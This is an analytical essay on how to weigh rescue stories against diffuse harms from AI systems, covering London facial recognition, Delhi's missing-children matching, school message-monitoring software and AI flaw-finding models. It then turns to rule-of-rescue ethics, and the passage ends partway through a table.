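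A mistaken stop can still be unpleasant. In February 2024 the system matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers near London Bridge questioned him, asked him to prove who he was, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. He told the BBC it was "intimidating".

### Stops that the false-alert count leaves out

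Only about half of the alerts in 2026 led to an arrest. Around 1,050 ended with no action and 310 with some other outcome. Big Brother Watch (2025), a British civil-liberties group, objected that most people flagged in the previous year were not wanted for arrest.

That is correct, but the alerts weren't necessarily mistakes. The watchlist also includes people like Cheneler, who are free but must obey court conditions. Police Professional reports that officers found a breach of conditions 21% of the time. So in about four out of five checks, officers stopped someone who, as far as they could tell, was complying. The police count such an alert as true because the software recognised the right person.

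These stops burden people with criminal records, for whom few council members will feel much sympathy. But officers could not have caught Cheneler without stopping people in his position to check on them. The value of the checks depends on how serious the breaches are. Being alone with a six-year-old is much worse than most breaches would be. In another case the police have publicised, a registered sex offender had used a private browsing app that hid his search history.

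### Eight of the ten were Black

Eight of the ten people the system wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

Whether the imbalance was significant depends on who walked past the cameras. If 30% of them were Black and the system was equally likely to misidentify anyone, the chance that at least eight of ten false alerts would involve Black people would be less than two in a thousand. If half were Black, it would be about 5%. The deployment log doesn't record ethnicity, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures. But the imbalance is hard to attribute to chance unless the crowds were about half Black.

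The software could be equally good at telling all faces apart and still produce this result. A false alert happens when a passer-by resembles someone on the watchlist. If Black people are over-represented on the list, a Black passer-by has more people to be mistaken for. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* cites National Physical Laboratory tests that found the system balanced across ethnic groups at the thresholds the police use. Those tests are good evidence about the software, but they don't establish who is most often misidentified when the police use it with their own watchlist on the streets they choose.

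Few people are affected either way. If the 962 arrests were worth making and required the cameras, eight mistaken alerts in a year would be a weak reason to give up those arrests. The alerts are a better reason to publish the ethnic make-up of the watchlist.

### What the arrests add

Some of the arrests almost certainly depended on the cameras. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025, they picked out a man the courts had wanted for nearly ten years for harassing a woman. Ordinary methods had plainly failed to find him, but someone wanted for only three days might have been caught anyway. If the police published how long each person had been wanted, outsiders could roughly estimate how many of the arrests credited to the cameras would not have happened without them.

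Some arrests lead to no result in court, and some protect no one in particular. Since the start of 2024, the police have made more than 2,100 arrests with the cameras and charged or cautioned more than 1,400 people. About a quarter of the arrests were for violence against women and girls. Of the first 1,035 arrests, 93 were of registered sex offenders, and few of those offenders can have been walking with a child. The police's most vivid story therefore represents a small part of what the cameras are used for.

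The force's rules also allow it to set up cameras where missing people are likely to be, but none of the 295 deployments in 2026 was for that purpose. The police classed them all as crime hotspot or event deployments, though some of the watchlists may have included missing people.

The most important claim for the West End is that cameras reduce crime. From October 2025 to March 2026, the police attached cameras to street furniture in Croydon, in south London, and switched them on for 24 operations. The operations led to 173 arrests and one false alert among more than 470,000 passers-by. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* adds that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier.

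Taking wanted people off the streets could well have contributed to the fall. But the comparison is between one place and its own past, so the fall might also reflect more officers on foot or a decline across London. The police would have needed to compare it with a similar high street without the cameras to separate these causes.

Results from one place may not carry over to another either. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that rail police in London spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces. The trial produced one false match and led directly to no arrests. At the Metropolitan Police's 2026 rate, scanning that many faces would have led to about 160 arrests. The software matters less here than whom the police put on the watchlist, where they put the cameras and how many officers stand nearby. Readers of a rescue story from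 a van in Denmark Hill learn none of this about a railway station.

### The ruling on legality

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the force to court and lost in April 2026. The High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) held that the force's policy limits officers' discretion clearly enough to be lawful. The policy restricts where cameras can go and who can be on a watchlist, and requires senior officers to authorise each deployment after considering whether it is proportionate.

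The judges said they were not concerned with the merits of the technology. The claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate, and had brought no claim under the duty of public bodies to consider equality. The court refused to admit expert reports on how effective the cameras were and how much of London they could cover, because neither question was relevant to the case.

The head of the force, Mark Rowley, welcomed the judgment and said, "It works." He may be right, but the court did not rule on that question. Local Government Lawyer's *Met Police to roll out permanent static facial recognition cameras* reports that the claimants plan to appeal. *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (Foot, 2026) reports that the campaign group Liberty wants the police to pause until Parliament has passed the facial recognition law that the government has promised.

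London's system does very well on recorded errors, with almost 90 arrests for every confirmed false alert in 2026. Much of the remaining disagreement is about the scanning itself. The police scan about 3,100 faces for each arrest, and the system immediately deletes the data of anyone it doesn't match. People who think a deleted scan does no harm will find the cameras easy to support. Carlo argues that scanning can discourage people from attending protests. That harm would be diffuse, and the log can't show how many people stayed at home.

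### Delhi: 2,930 matches in four days

In April 2018 India's Ministry of Women and Child Development told the Delhi High Court that police had tried facial recognition on about 45,000 children living in children's homes, and that in four days the software had matched 2,930 of them with photographs of missing children. News organisations around the world reported that it had found almost 3,000 missing children.

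The test arose from a court case about a missing child. Bachpan Bachao Andolan, an Indian children's rights group, had pressed for facial recognition, and its argument was sensible. India had perhaps 200,000 missing children, and more photographs than anyone could compare by hand. If a child in a children's home is too young or frightened to give an address, software could identify her from a family photograph when officials could not.

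But a match means only that two photographs may show the same child. Someone still has to check it, find the parents and confirm the relationship. The famous number was a count of matches, and it came without a count of children who had gone home.

Four months later, in August 2018, the Delhi police told the same court that the system's accuracy was 2%. In January 2019 the judges complained that it had not helped to solve missing-children cases. In August 2019 the ministry said that accuracy was below 1% and that the software could not tell boys from girls, the Press Trust of India reported.

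News reports did not explain what "accuracy" meant. If it meant that 2% of matches were correct, about 59 of the 2,930 children had been identified. If it meant that the system recognised 2% of the missing children it looked for, the figure does not show how many of the 2,930 matches were right. Even on the first, worse reading, reuniting 59 children with their families would be an excellent result for four days' work, as long as officials checked every match before calling any parents. A wrong match could devastate a family if it reached them, but would only waste time if staff rejected it before then.

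The police kept using facial recognition. In December 2019 *The Indian Express* reported that they had used it to screen the crowd at a rally held by the prime minister, Narendra Modi, after filming people at protests. In March 2020 the home minister, Amit Shah, told parliament that the technology had identified more than 1,100 people who took part in that February's deadly riots in the city.

In 2022, the police answered freedom-of-information requests from the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group. They said that they treated a similarity of 80% as a positive match and might still investigate people who scored lower. They also cited the High Court's order in the missing-child case as authority for using the technology, so an order meant to help find lost children had become something close to a standing permission to identify people in crowds.

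The risk of error had also shifted to different people. In a children's home, the software's mistakes harmed children and parents who could also benefit from its successes. A man wrongly matched to a face in a riot gains nothing from the system and could go to jail.

Facial recognition has improved a lot since 2018, so Delhi's figures don't indicate how well current products work. London's record shows how much better a system can perform. But Delhi's story spread around the world because of a number that the authorities undermined in court within months, and the correction got far less attention.

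### Software that reads pupils' messages

Many American schools pay companies to scan what pupils write on school accounts and laptops. The software looks for words that suggest self-harm, violence or bullying. With some products, a company employee reads the flagged text before anyone contacts the school. If the danger seems urgent and the school is closed, company staff may call the police.

In December 2024, Ellen Barry of *The New York Times* described a case from Neosho, Missouri. A girl wrote on her school laptop that she planned to end her life. The software raised an alert, police officers woke her mother in the night, and her mother got her to hospital. School officials deciding whether to buy such software may understandably feel that one case like this is worth the price.

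Companies also estimate how many lives they have saved. Gaggle, one of the largest, put its total at 5,790 pupils between 2018 and 2023. By 2025 it was monitoring about six million pupils in 1,500 districts.

This estimate can hardly be right. Roughly 2,000 American children of school age die by suicide each year, and public schools have about 50 million pupils. At that rate, about 240 of the six million pupils Gaggle monitored would die each year. Gaggle's estimate implies that it saved almost 1,160 lives a year. For that to be true, those pupils would have died at nearly six times the national rate without Gaggle.

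A more plausible explanation is that the company counted serious alerts as lives saved. Most young people who think about suicide, or even plan it, do not die by suicide, so an alert is not the same as a death prevented. It can still be very valuable to a suffering child, since it may bring help she would not have asked for.

#### 1,200 alerts in Lawrence, Kansas

Two press investigations in 2025 provide part of the missing record. In August, Sharon Lurie of the Associated Press reported that Gaggle had flagged about 1,200 incidents to the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. Officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nothing to worry about, including more than 200 false alarms about homework. They thought the other 400 or so deserved attention, which is a much better result than critics of the software might expect.

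How much harm a false alarm does depends on how adults respond. A teacher who glances at a flagged essay and closes the file loses a minute. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl made an offensive joke in an online chat about killing Mexicans, and her school's software flagged it. Police arrested her, and according to a lawsuit they strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school should have treated the joke as a chance to teach her. He has a point, but a company that sells alerts to schools can expect some schools to call the police.

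In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 cases in which officials sent a pupil to hospital for a psychiatric examination without consent. Some of those examinations may have saved a life and others may have frightened a child who had only written something gloomy, but the totals don't distinguish between them.

The other investigation, by *The Seattle Times* and the Associated Press, came out in March. Reporters asked the school district in Vancouver, Washington, for records about its monitoring. They received links to almost 3,500 pieces of pupils' writing with the names still on them, and the files had no password protection. The pupils had written about depression, abuse and their sexuality. At least six may have been outed to school officials as gay or transgender. Gaggle later made such links expire after 72 hours.

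This harm would not appear in a count of false alarms, because the file could expose a troubled pupil even if the software flagged her correctly. Pupils without their own computers are the most exposed, since they do all their writing on school computers.

Cinnamon Bloss and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies in 2025. Twelve offered monitoring around the clock, but only six said people reviewed what the software flagged.

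#### Why no school can tell whether it works

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, found very little evidence about either benefits or risks. School staff told the researchers that alerts had identified pupils in danger whom they would otherwise have missed. These accounts deserve serious attention because a teacher often knows whether anyone was already worried about a child. But RAND found no research that had comprehensively examined how the software affects suicide prevention, and the 2025 investigations did not find a controlled study either.

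A single district can't fill the gap from its own experience. At the national rate, a district with 10,000 pupils would expect one suicide every two and a half years. Five years without a death would happen by chance about 14% of the time. Officials who bought the software at the start of such a period might sincerely believe it had worked.

The software's effect on deaths would be hard to measure, even in a national experiment. If it prevented one suicide in five, researchers would need about nine million pupils with the software and nine million without it for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual standard of evidence. They could learn more from events that happen more often, such as hospital visits for self-harm. If a state gave the software to a randomly chosen half of its willing districts this year and to the rest next year, researchers could compare the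 two halves without denying it to anyone for long.

The schools' record disproves the vendor's number but doesn't show that the software is useless. Nobody knows yet whether the software prevents deaths, and nobody has counted the pupils who stopped writing honestly because they knew someone might read what they wrote.

### AI models that find security flaws

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its owner did not intend, such as reading private files. Someone who finds one can report it to the program's maintainers, who write a patch to fix it, or can use it to break in. Finding flaws is the clearest example of a dual-use capability among the four because the search is the same in both cases.

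In July 2025 Google told a rescue story about Big Sleep, its AI agent for finding software flaws. Google's security analysts had seen signs that attackers were preparing to exploit a flaw in SQLite, a small database program found in almost every phone. Big Sleep helped find the flaw, and the maintainers patched it before the attack. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw. The analysts deserve part of the credit because their warning came first, but the danger was specific and the patch removed it.

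Anthropic told a similar story in April 2026, when it launched Project Glasswing. Its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic used these findings to justify giving the model to selected companies that defend important software while keeping it from the public. This conclusion is narrower than those most rescue stories are used to support. The evidence fits it well, because defenders have good reason to want early access to a model that can find flaws experts overlooked for decades.

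#### 217 flaws fixed

A flaw stops being dangerous only when somebody fixes it and users install the fix. In November 2026, the Infosecurity Magazine article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* described a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. On those figures, about 4% had been fixed.

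The percentage will probably rise, since patches take time and many of the reports may be recent. Maintainers may also have fixed some flaws that the ledger does not yet show as fixed. The 217 fixes could be a large benefit if they included the worst flaws. But most of the flaws had not been fixed, and anyone who hears that a model has found thousands of them may assume that they had.

The delay matters because finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. Volunteers maintain much of the world's essential software, and each report gives them work. In July 2025 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, wrote that about a fifth of the security reports he received were worthless text written by AI, and that only about 5% of all reports described a real flaw. In January 2026 his project announced that it would stop paying for reports. But a few months after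 his July complaint, Stenberg also praised a researcher whose AI tools had led to about 50 corrections in curl. Those findings differed from the worthless reports because someone competent had checked them.

Publishing a patch can also help attackers. They compare the old program with the new one and work out the flaw from what changed. Anyone who has not installed the update is then in more danger than before. AI can speed up that comparison, so a hospital that used to have weeks to update its computers may have only days.

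#### The attackers' side

Attackers use the same kinds of models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80% to 90% of the work. The group succeeded in only a few cases. Some of the passwords that Claude reported obtaining did not work, which hindered the attackers.

A year later, in November 2026, CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial models.

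This rise, even set against the patched flaws, is not enough to show that the attackers are winning. The British agency also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the ones it had seen. That suggests most of the attackers exploited ordinary carelessness and did not need a model that could find a 27-year-old flaw. Restricting the best flaw-finding models might therefore have prevented few of these attacks, particularly as the attackers often used other models.

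In the long run, this skill may favour defenders, because a properly fixed flaw is gone for everyone who updates, and attackers have to find another. In the short run, it may favour attackers, who need only one open flaw while defenders have to deal with all of them. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. The break-ins that patches prevent leave no trace, and many victims of successful attacks never report them.

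### The four records compared

The best-known stories were a poor guide to which system had the best record. The Delhi story seemed to show almost 3,000 rescues in four days, but that system had the worst reported accuracy. The schools' story describes the clearest danger to a child, but the evidence that the software saves lives is weak. The London story involves a crime that might never have happened, yet that system has very few recorded errors.

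| System | What the headline number counted | How often alerts were right | Who bears the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| London's cameras | Arrests | Over 99% in 2026 | People wrongly stopped, most of them Black in 2024–25 |
| Delhi's search | Possible matches | 2% or less, if "accuracy" meant correct matches | Families at first, later people in crowds |
| School monitoring | Estimated lives saved | About a third in one Kansas district | Pupils, especially those who rely on school laptops |
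| Flaw-finding models | Flaws found | No overall figure; 4% marked as fixed | Maintainers, and users who have not updated |

The percentages measure different things. A false alert in London means the software picked the wrong person, whereas a false alarm in Kansas means it identified the right pupil but misclassified what she wrote. Not every system needs to be as accurate as London's. A school counsellor might be glad to read three messages to find one child in trouble, but arresting someone on those odds would be unacceptable.

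A low error rate also can't make up for a missing benefit, since a system that never sent an alert would never send a false one. The rail trial in London produced only one false match but led to no arrests.

In all four cases, the published totals don't show how many rescues, arrests or prevented break-ins would have happened without the AI system. Errors have been easier to find, usually because someone other than the seller looked for them. In Delhi a court asked for results, in American schools reporters requested documents, and VulnCheck went through Anthropic's ledger. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a ledger that a critic could use, as do the London police for publishing figures for every deployment, including those that led to no arrests.

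London's police can still find out what the cameras add. They plan to work with local councils to choose more high-crime areas for cameras, and to speed up installation from 2027. If they drew lots to decide which suitable areas got cameras first, they could compare crime there with crime in the areas still waiting.

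## Whether an identifiable life should count for more

Even if the London police found out exactly what their cameras add, someone could accept every figure and still believe that a rescued child should count for more than an unknown victim, because that is a moral question.

Philosophers often discuss this question using the example of a mine. Suppose a collapse has trapped one miner, who will die unless the company pays for a rescue. The same money would buy safety work that cuts the risk of death by 1 in 500 for each of 1,000 other miners who will work there in future. The company can't afford both.

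The rescue would save exactly one person, while the safety work would save two on average. If the miners' risks are independent, the safety work has about a 14% chance of saving nobody and a 59% chance of saving at least two people.

### The rule of rescue

In 1986 the medical ethicist Albert Jonsen described a "rule of rescue", the felt duty to save an identifiable person in peril even when the money would save more lives elsewhere. He had helped to assess new medical technologies and, according to *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis*, noticed that decision-makers were willing to judge treatments by efficiency when the treatments improved lives, but not when they saved them. Charlton (2021), in *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue in its approach to highly specialised technologies?*, quotes his comparison of this duty to throwing "a rope to the drowning". Jonsen thought the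 duty had great moral significance but seemed to grow into "a compulsion, more instinctive than rational".

McKie and Richardson (2003), in *The rule of rescue*, offer a defence that should appeal even to people who care only about total well-being. Rescues strengthen people's belief that they live in a community that values life highly, and this makes them better off. Richardson and McKie (2017) argue that the usual measures of health benefits omit this benefit. If the company digs out the trapped miner, the other 1,000 will know that it would dig for them too. If their reassurance is worth more than one life, the rescue does more good than the safety work.

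That could be true, but the reassurance depends on which deaths people hear about. Miners might feel less valued if they learned that two colleagues had died because the company skipped the safety work. McKie and Richardson also accept that their defence has a fairness problem, because being identifiable doesn't seem a morally relevant reason to favour one person over another.

Nancy Jecker, in *The Problem with Rescue Medicine* (2012), argues that standard principles of justice do not support the rule of rescue and that we should reject it in many situations. Sinclair (2021) accepts that we sometimes have a duty to save a dying person at great cost, but denies that the duty comes from the person being identifiable.

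### Oregon's list of treatments

Around 1990, Oregon ranked medical treatments to decide which ones its health programme for poor people would cover. The first ranking used cost-effectiveness, meaning how much health each dollar buys. This method can put a cheap treatment with a small benefit above an expensive one that saves lives. Oregon's list ranked capping teeth above removing an inflamed appendix, although people can die of untreated appendicitis.

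Officials and the public found this unacceptable, and the state substantially reordered the list, moving treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery to the top. In 1991 the physician David Hadorn described the episode as a conflict between cost-effectiveness and the rule of rescue.

Yet the patients were not identifiable. The officials moved the operation up the list without knowing whose appendix would become inflamed the following year. They rejected the idea that capping enough teeth could matter more than saving a life. That is no reason to favor the trapped miner over the other 1,000, since the safety work saves lives too.

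### NICE's current position

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new treatments are good value for the health service in England. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. After the government raised the limits, NICE has since April 2026 normally approved medicines that cost up to £25,000 to £35,000 for each QALY gained. NICE's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* predicts that the change will allow it to recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year.

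In *Our principles*, NICE states that it "cannot apply the 'rule of rescue'", which it defines as the desire to help an identifiable person in mortal danger regardless of cost. It explains that the health service's money must also meet the needs of other people, now and in future, "who are not known and not represented".

NICE does give some patients extra weight, however. Under its manual for assessing treatments (NICE, 2022, last updated March 2026), all QALYs count equally by default, but committees can multiply a medicine's benefits by 1.2 or 1.7 if it treats a severe condition. For some drugs for very rare diseases, the usual limit is £100,000 per QALY, and committees can give very large benefits up to three times the normal weight.

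Charlton argues that in practice these rare-disease decisions follow the rule of rescue. By 2021 NICE had assessed 13 such drugs and approved them all, including one it expected to treat a single patient a year. Patients and carers had told its committees what living with the disease was like, while nobody knew which other patients would lose treatment to pay for the drugs. Charlton estimates that other patients probably lost between 6 and 60 QALYs for each one gained at these prices. Charlton also finds that NICE never fully explained its reasons, though it may have had good ones.

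The weights for severity are easier to defend, because they apply equally to patients whom doctors have not yet diagnosed. They also limit how much priority a patient can get. If the mining company used NICE's highest severity weight, the trapped miner would count as 1.7 lives, and the company would narrowly favor the safety work, which would save two. It would rescue him if it used the weight of three that NICE allows for rare-disease drugs with the largest benefits.

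Individual patients have influenced English policy more directly. In 2005, health officials in Stoke refused to pay for a woman's breast-cancer drug, Herceptin. The health secretary questioned the decision, and the officials gave way under pressure. Sinclair's paper *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* recounts that officials elsewhere then began funding the drug too, and that cases like this led NICE to relax its limits for life-extending treatments in 2009. Although the first patient was an identifiable person in danger, most of the people who benefited from the new policy were not yet ill when NICE adopted it.

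### Two lives or one

The simplest answer to the mine example is to add up expected lives. Two is more than one, so the company should do the safety work.

The trapped miner could reasonably object that this treats 1,000 small risks as if one person bore them all, when none of the others has as much at stake as he does. He will die if the company doesn't rescue him, whereas rescuing him would reduce each of the others' chances of living by at most 1 in 500.

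This objection has force under contractualism, a moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon. Under this theory, an action is permissible only if it can be justified by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) explains that contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time, which means that many weak complaints can't add up to outweigh a strong one. But contractualists disagree about whether to measure a complaint by a person's chances at the time of the decision or by what eventually happens to them.

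### Judging by prospects beforehand

In *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), the philosopher Johann Frick defends judging by each person's chances beforehand. On this view, the trapped miner has by far the strongest complaint, and the company should rescue him. Any of the others would have the same priority if they were trapped instead, so the view doesn't imply that his life is worth more.

The difficulty appears when many more people are at risk. In *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, Stefánsson imagines that the money could instead reduce the risk for ten million miners by ten percentage points each, saving a million lives on average. The trapped miner still has more at stake than any one of them. Frick agrees that it would be wrong to save him then, and treats fairness to the person most at risk as one reason among several. But as Stefánsson points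 out, Frick offers no principled way to decide when the number of lives should outweigh fairness.

Norman Daniels also thinks it matters that the trapped miner faces a concentrated risk, but only enough to break a tie. If the safety work would save one life on average, his view would favour the rescue. Since it would save two, his view favours the safety work. This avoids letting a million people die to save one, but it gives the miner almost no extra weight, even though the principle was supposed to recognise how much worse off he is.

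Stefánsson proposes a compromise in which the same increase in someone's chance of survival usually matters more if the chance was low to begin with. Suppose the moral value of a chance is its square root. Raising the trapped miner's chance from zero to one then adds one unit of value. Raising the chances of 1,000 miners from 99% to 99.2% adds about 1.0045 units, so the two options are almost equal. If the value of further increases fell slightly faster as the chance rose, the company should rescue him, but no plausible version of the proposal would let him outweigh a million lives.

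This gives a better account of the numbers than either Frick's view or Daniels's, but Stefánsson concedes that an extra chance of survival may become *more* valuable when a person is already very close to certain survival, because making someone completely safe is special. Miners with a 99% chance of survival may be close enough for this to apply, in which case the theory might not favour the trapped miner. Most people whom a camera network might save or harm are even closer to certain survival.

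*Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John, 2014) finds that judging by prospects fits many people's intuitions about whether to save the greater number or those most at risk. But John doubts that it can be made to fit all of them.

### Judging by outcomes

If the company skips the safety work, about two of the 1,000 miners will probably die. Each will have a name and a family, and each will lose as much as the trapped miner would have. Contractualists who judge by outcomes therefore think each future victim's complaint is as strong as his. Scanlon allows the larger number to break a tie between equally strong complaints, which would favour the safety work.

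This is a problem for ordinary policies. A vaccine may protect thousands of people from a disease and kill one who has a rare reaction. If we treat that person's complaint as being about death rather than a tiny risk of death, it seems strong enough to block the vaccine whenever the disease is mild for everyone else. Aaron James, in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), warns that judging by actual outcomes makes it hard to justify the risks that most public policies create.

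Zameska judges by outcomes but still finds a reason to favour some identified people. Suppose you must either fire a revolver at a man, with one bullet in its six chambers, or destroy a closed box that has a one in six chance of containing somebody. Each option has the same chance of killing one person. Zameska argues that you should destroy the box, because the man certainly exists. If you fired at him and the box was empty, you would have endangered him to protect nobody, which you could not justify to him.

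The argument becomes hard to accept if the box might contain 100 people. Destroying it would then kill about 17 people on average, while firing the revolver would kill a sixth of a person. Zameska admits that sparing the man looks implausible here, but attributes this to contractualism's general rule against adding up different people's complaints. The argument also gives little reason to favor the trapped miner. If the other 1,000 already work for the company, they certainly exist too, and like the man facing the revolver, they may or may not die.

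### If nobody knew who was trapped

The philosopher Caspar Hare argues in *Should We Wish Well to All?* (2016) that we should do whatever gives everybody the best prospects. This principle can be used to argue against favouring identified people.

Suppose managers know that one of 1,001 miners is trapped, but not which one. For all they know, each miner has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the person a rescue would save, and almost a 1 in 500 chance of being saved by the safety work. The safety work is the better choice for every miner, so Hare's principle favours it. Now suppose a clerk finds out that the trapped man is called Tom. It would be strange if learning his name meant the company had to rescue him and let two people die on average.

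Tom can reasonably reply that the safety work was best for everyone only given what the managers didn't know, and that it was never good for him. Managers who avoided learning his name so that they could ignore him would be treating him badly. But his reply rests on the certainty that he will die without help, not on his name, so a man whose name nobody knows, tapping on a pipe underground, has the same claim.

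### When the person is already safe

Now suppose the company has rescued Tom, and his story persuades its directors to buy digging equipment for future rescues. The equipment would save one of the 1,000 miners on average, while safety work for the same price would save two. Tom is already safe and doesn't need either.

Nobody in this choice faces near-certain death. Each miner has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being saved by the equipment and a 1 in 500 chance of being saved by the safety work. Adding up lives, judging by prospects and judging by outcomes now all favor the safety work. A director who felt bound to dig for Tom can consistently vote for it.

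A council considering cameras is in the same position, because the baby in Missouri is already safe and nobody knows whom the cameras will save or harm next year. Suppose the invented camera tool serves two million residents, all equally likely to benefit or suffer. Each year, a resident has a 1 in 200,000 chance of being rescued and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrongful stop or exposure. A resident who thought only of her own prospects would want the tool if a rescue mattered more than 200 times as much as one of these harms, which is the same threshold as before. James recognises the general problem that judging purely by expected outcomes may lead to the same recommendations as ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

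The two methods give different answers when some people bear more of the risk. If all 2,000 harms fell on the same group of 50,000 residents, each would have a 1 in 25 chance of being harmed every year. Judging by prospects would then give extra weight to their complaints, which favors the people the cameras endanger rather than the child in the story.

McKie and Richardson's argument about reassurance does apply to deployment, because residents may feel safer knowing that the police have the cameras. But residents may also feel watched, and a council should take that into account if it counts reassurance.

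### Preparing for the next emergency

A defender of the cameras can reply that next year's missing child will be identifiable on the night she disappears. The police will then have a duty to look for her, and they can't build a camera network in an hour. Similarly, a mining company that takes its duty to rescue seriously buys a drill before anybody is trapped.

This is a good reason to prepare, but the people the network harms will become identifiable too. A woman hiding from a violent former partner becomes an identifiable person in danger once he learns her address. As with the missile attack, the emergency also justifies only an exception, in this case for finding people in immediate danger. Even that exception would require recording everyone beforehand.

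Some deployments do help people who are identifiable when officials make the decision. When Delhi's police compared children in children's homes with photographs of missing children, the parents of specific children were waiting for them. The defences of rescue apply to that search, but not to the police's later use of facial recognition on the crowd at a political rally. Similarly, patients with a rare disease may be waiting while NICE considers a drug for them, although its approval would also cover patients who are not yet born.

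NICE has shown how an institution can approve a promising AI system without an identifiable person to rescue. In November 2025 it conditionally recommended six AI tools that help doctors spot bowel growths that could become cancer. Because the tools showed promise, hospitals can use them while NICE gathers evidence about their long-term effects. NICE doesn't yet apply its extra weights for severity when it formally appraises devices and software.

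### Can enough small harms outweigh a death?

Someone who gives no priority to identified people might still refuse to weigh a child's life against 2,000 wrongful stops. They could object that a ten-minute delay is too trivial to count against a death, no matter how many people are delayed.

In Scanlon's best-known example, fallen equipment has trapped a man in a television station during a World Cup match, and he is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Freeing him at once would require interrupting the broadcast for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks we should free him no matter how many millions are watching. Most people agree, and Oregon's voters seem to have felt similarly that capping many people's teeth should not take priority over saving one person's life.

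The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve defends the more moderate view that we may add up harms only if each is serious enough compared with the worst harm at stake. Many lost legs might outweigh a death, but no number of headaches could. Charlton considers whether this view could justify NICE's spending on rare diseases and finds that it currently can't, because NICE doesn't know how seriously the patients who lose out are harmed. A council that doesn't know what happened to people its officers wrongly stopped has the same problem.

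Everyday risks make even the moderate view difficult to apply. People drive to the chemist to buy tablets for a headache, and each journey carries a tiny chance of killing someone. With enough journeys, somebody will die so that others can relieve their headaches, yet hardly anyone thinks these journeys are wrong. A defender of the view can answer that drivers accept the risk for their own benefit, but the journeys also endanger pedestrians, including those who never have headaches.

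The objection also applies to fewer harms than it first seems to. If the mine's safety work only prevented bruised thumbs, the company should rescue Tom however many thumbs it could protect. But the work prevents deaths. A 1 in 500 chance of dying may feel as minor as a bruise to each miner, but without the work about two of them will die.

Diffuse harms from a camera network can be like this. Suppose ten million drivers each face a one-in-a-million risk every year that somebody will use their stored movements to find and kill them. Each driver could sensibly ignore the risk, but about ten would be killed every year. Anyone who compares only individual prospects would have to put one person facing certain death ahead of all ten million drivers, which is the same mistake as saving one miner instead of a million.

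*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that judging by prospects can't explain why victims of useful but risky practices deserve compensation. If the risk was acceptable to everyone beforehand, the person who later suffers seems to have no complaint. Yet a city that keeps its cameras because they benefit most residents surely owes something to a driver whom officers held at gunpoint by mistake. A council member who agrees with Scanlon can leave the ten-minute delays out of the comparison, but she still has to count that driver and the woman whose former partner used the cameras to find her.

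## How to weigh a rescue against diffuse harm

A council could ask a small board to recommend whether the police should have a system like the camera tool, and for what purposes. The board could work through these steps:

1. Rule out any use that would violate somebody's rights, whatever its benefits.
2. List the options, including no system at all and a permission limited to emergencies.
3. Count the searches under each option, by purpose.
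4. Estimate the added rescues and added harms.
5. Each time the permission gets wider, divide the extra harms by the extra rescues.
6. Ask the elected council how many harms one rescue outweighs.
7. Change each uncertain number and see whether the recommendation changes.

The fifth step is easy to skip, and in the camera example it changes the answer.

### Separating the rescue from the system

Suppose, as before, that the invented system runs a million searches a year and is credited with ten rescues, three of which would not have happened without it. Suppose also that it caused the harm to all 2,000 people harmed. Full deployment is then worth it only if one rescue outweighs about 667 wrongful stops or exposures.

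That figure is an average over very different searches. Suppose 20,000 of them are urgent searches for missing people, and these yield eight of the ten credited rescues. If three in ten credited rescues are added and one search in 500 harms somebody, whatever its purpose, the totals divide like this:

| Searches | Number | Added rescues | People harmed | Harms per added rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
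| Urgent missing-person | 20,000 | 2.4 | 40 | 17 |
| All others | 980,000 | 0.6 | 1,960 | 3,270 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 3 | 2,000 | 667 |

A police chief who tells the council about a missing child is describing the first row of the table but asking for the third. If the council already allows urgent searches, it will get 2.4 of the three rescues without moving to the third row. Moving there would add 0.6 rescues and 1,960 harms, and the council should base its decision on that ratio of about 3,270 harms per additional rescue.

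Here is the net benefit of each option for people who value a rescue differently, measured in harms:

| One rescue outweighs | Urgent searches only | All searches | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harms | −16 | −1,970 | No tool |
| 100 harms | 200 | −1,700 | Urgent only |
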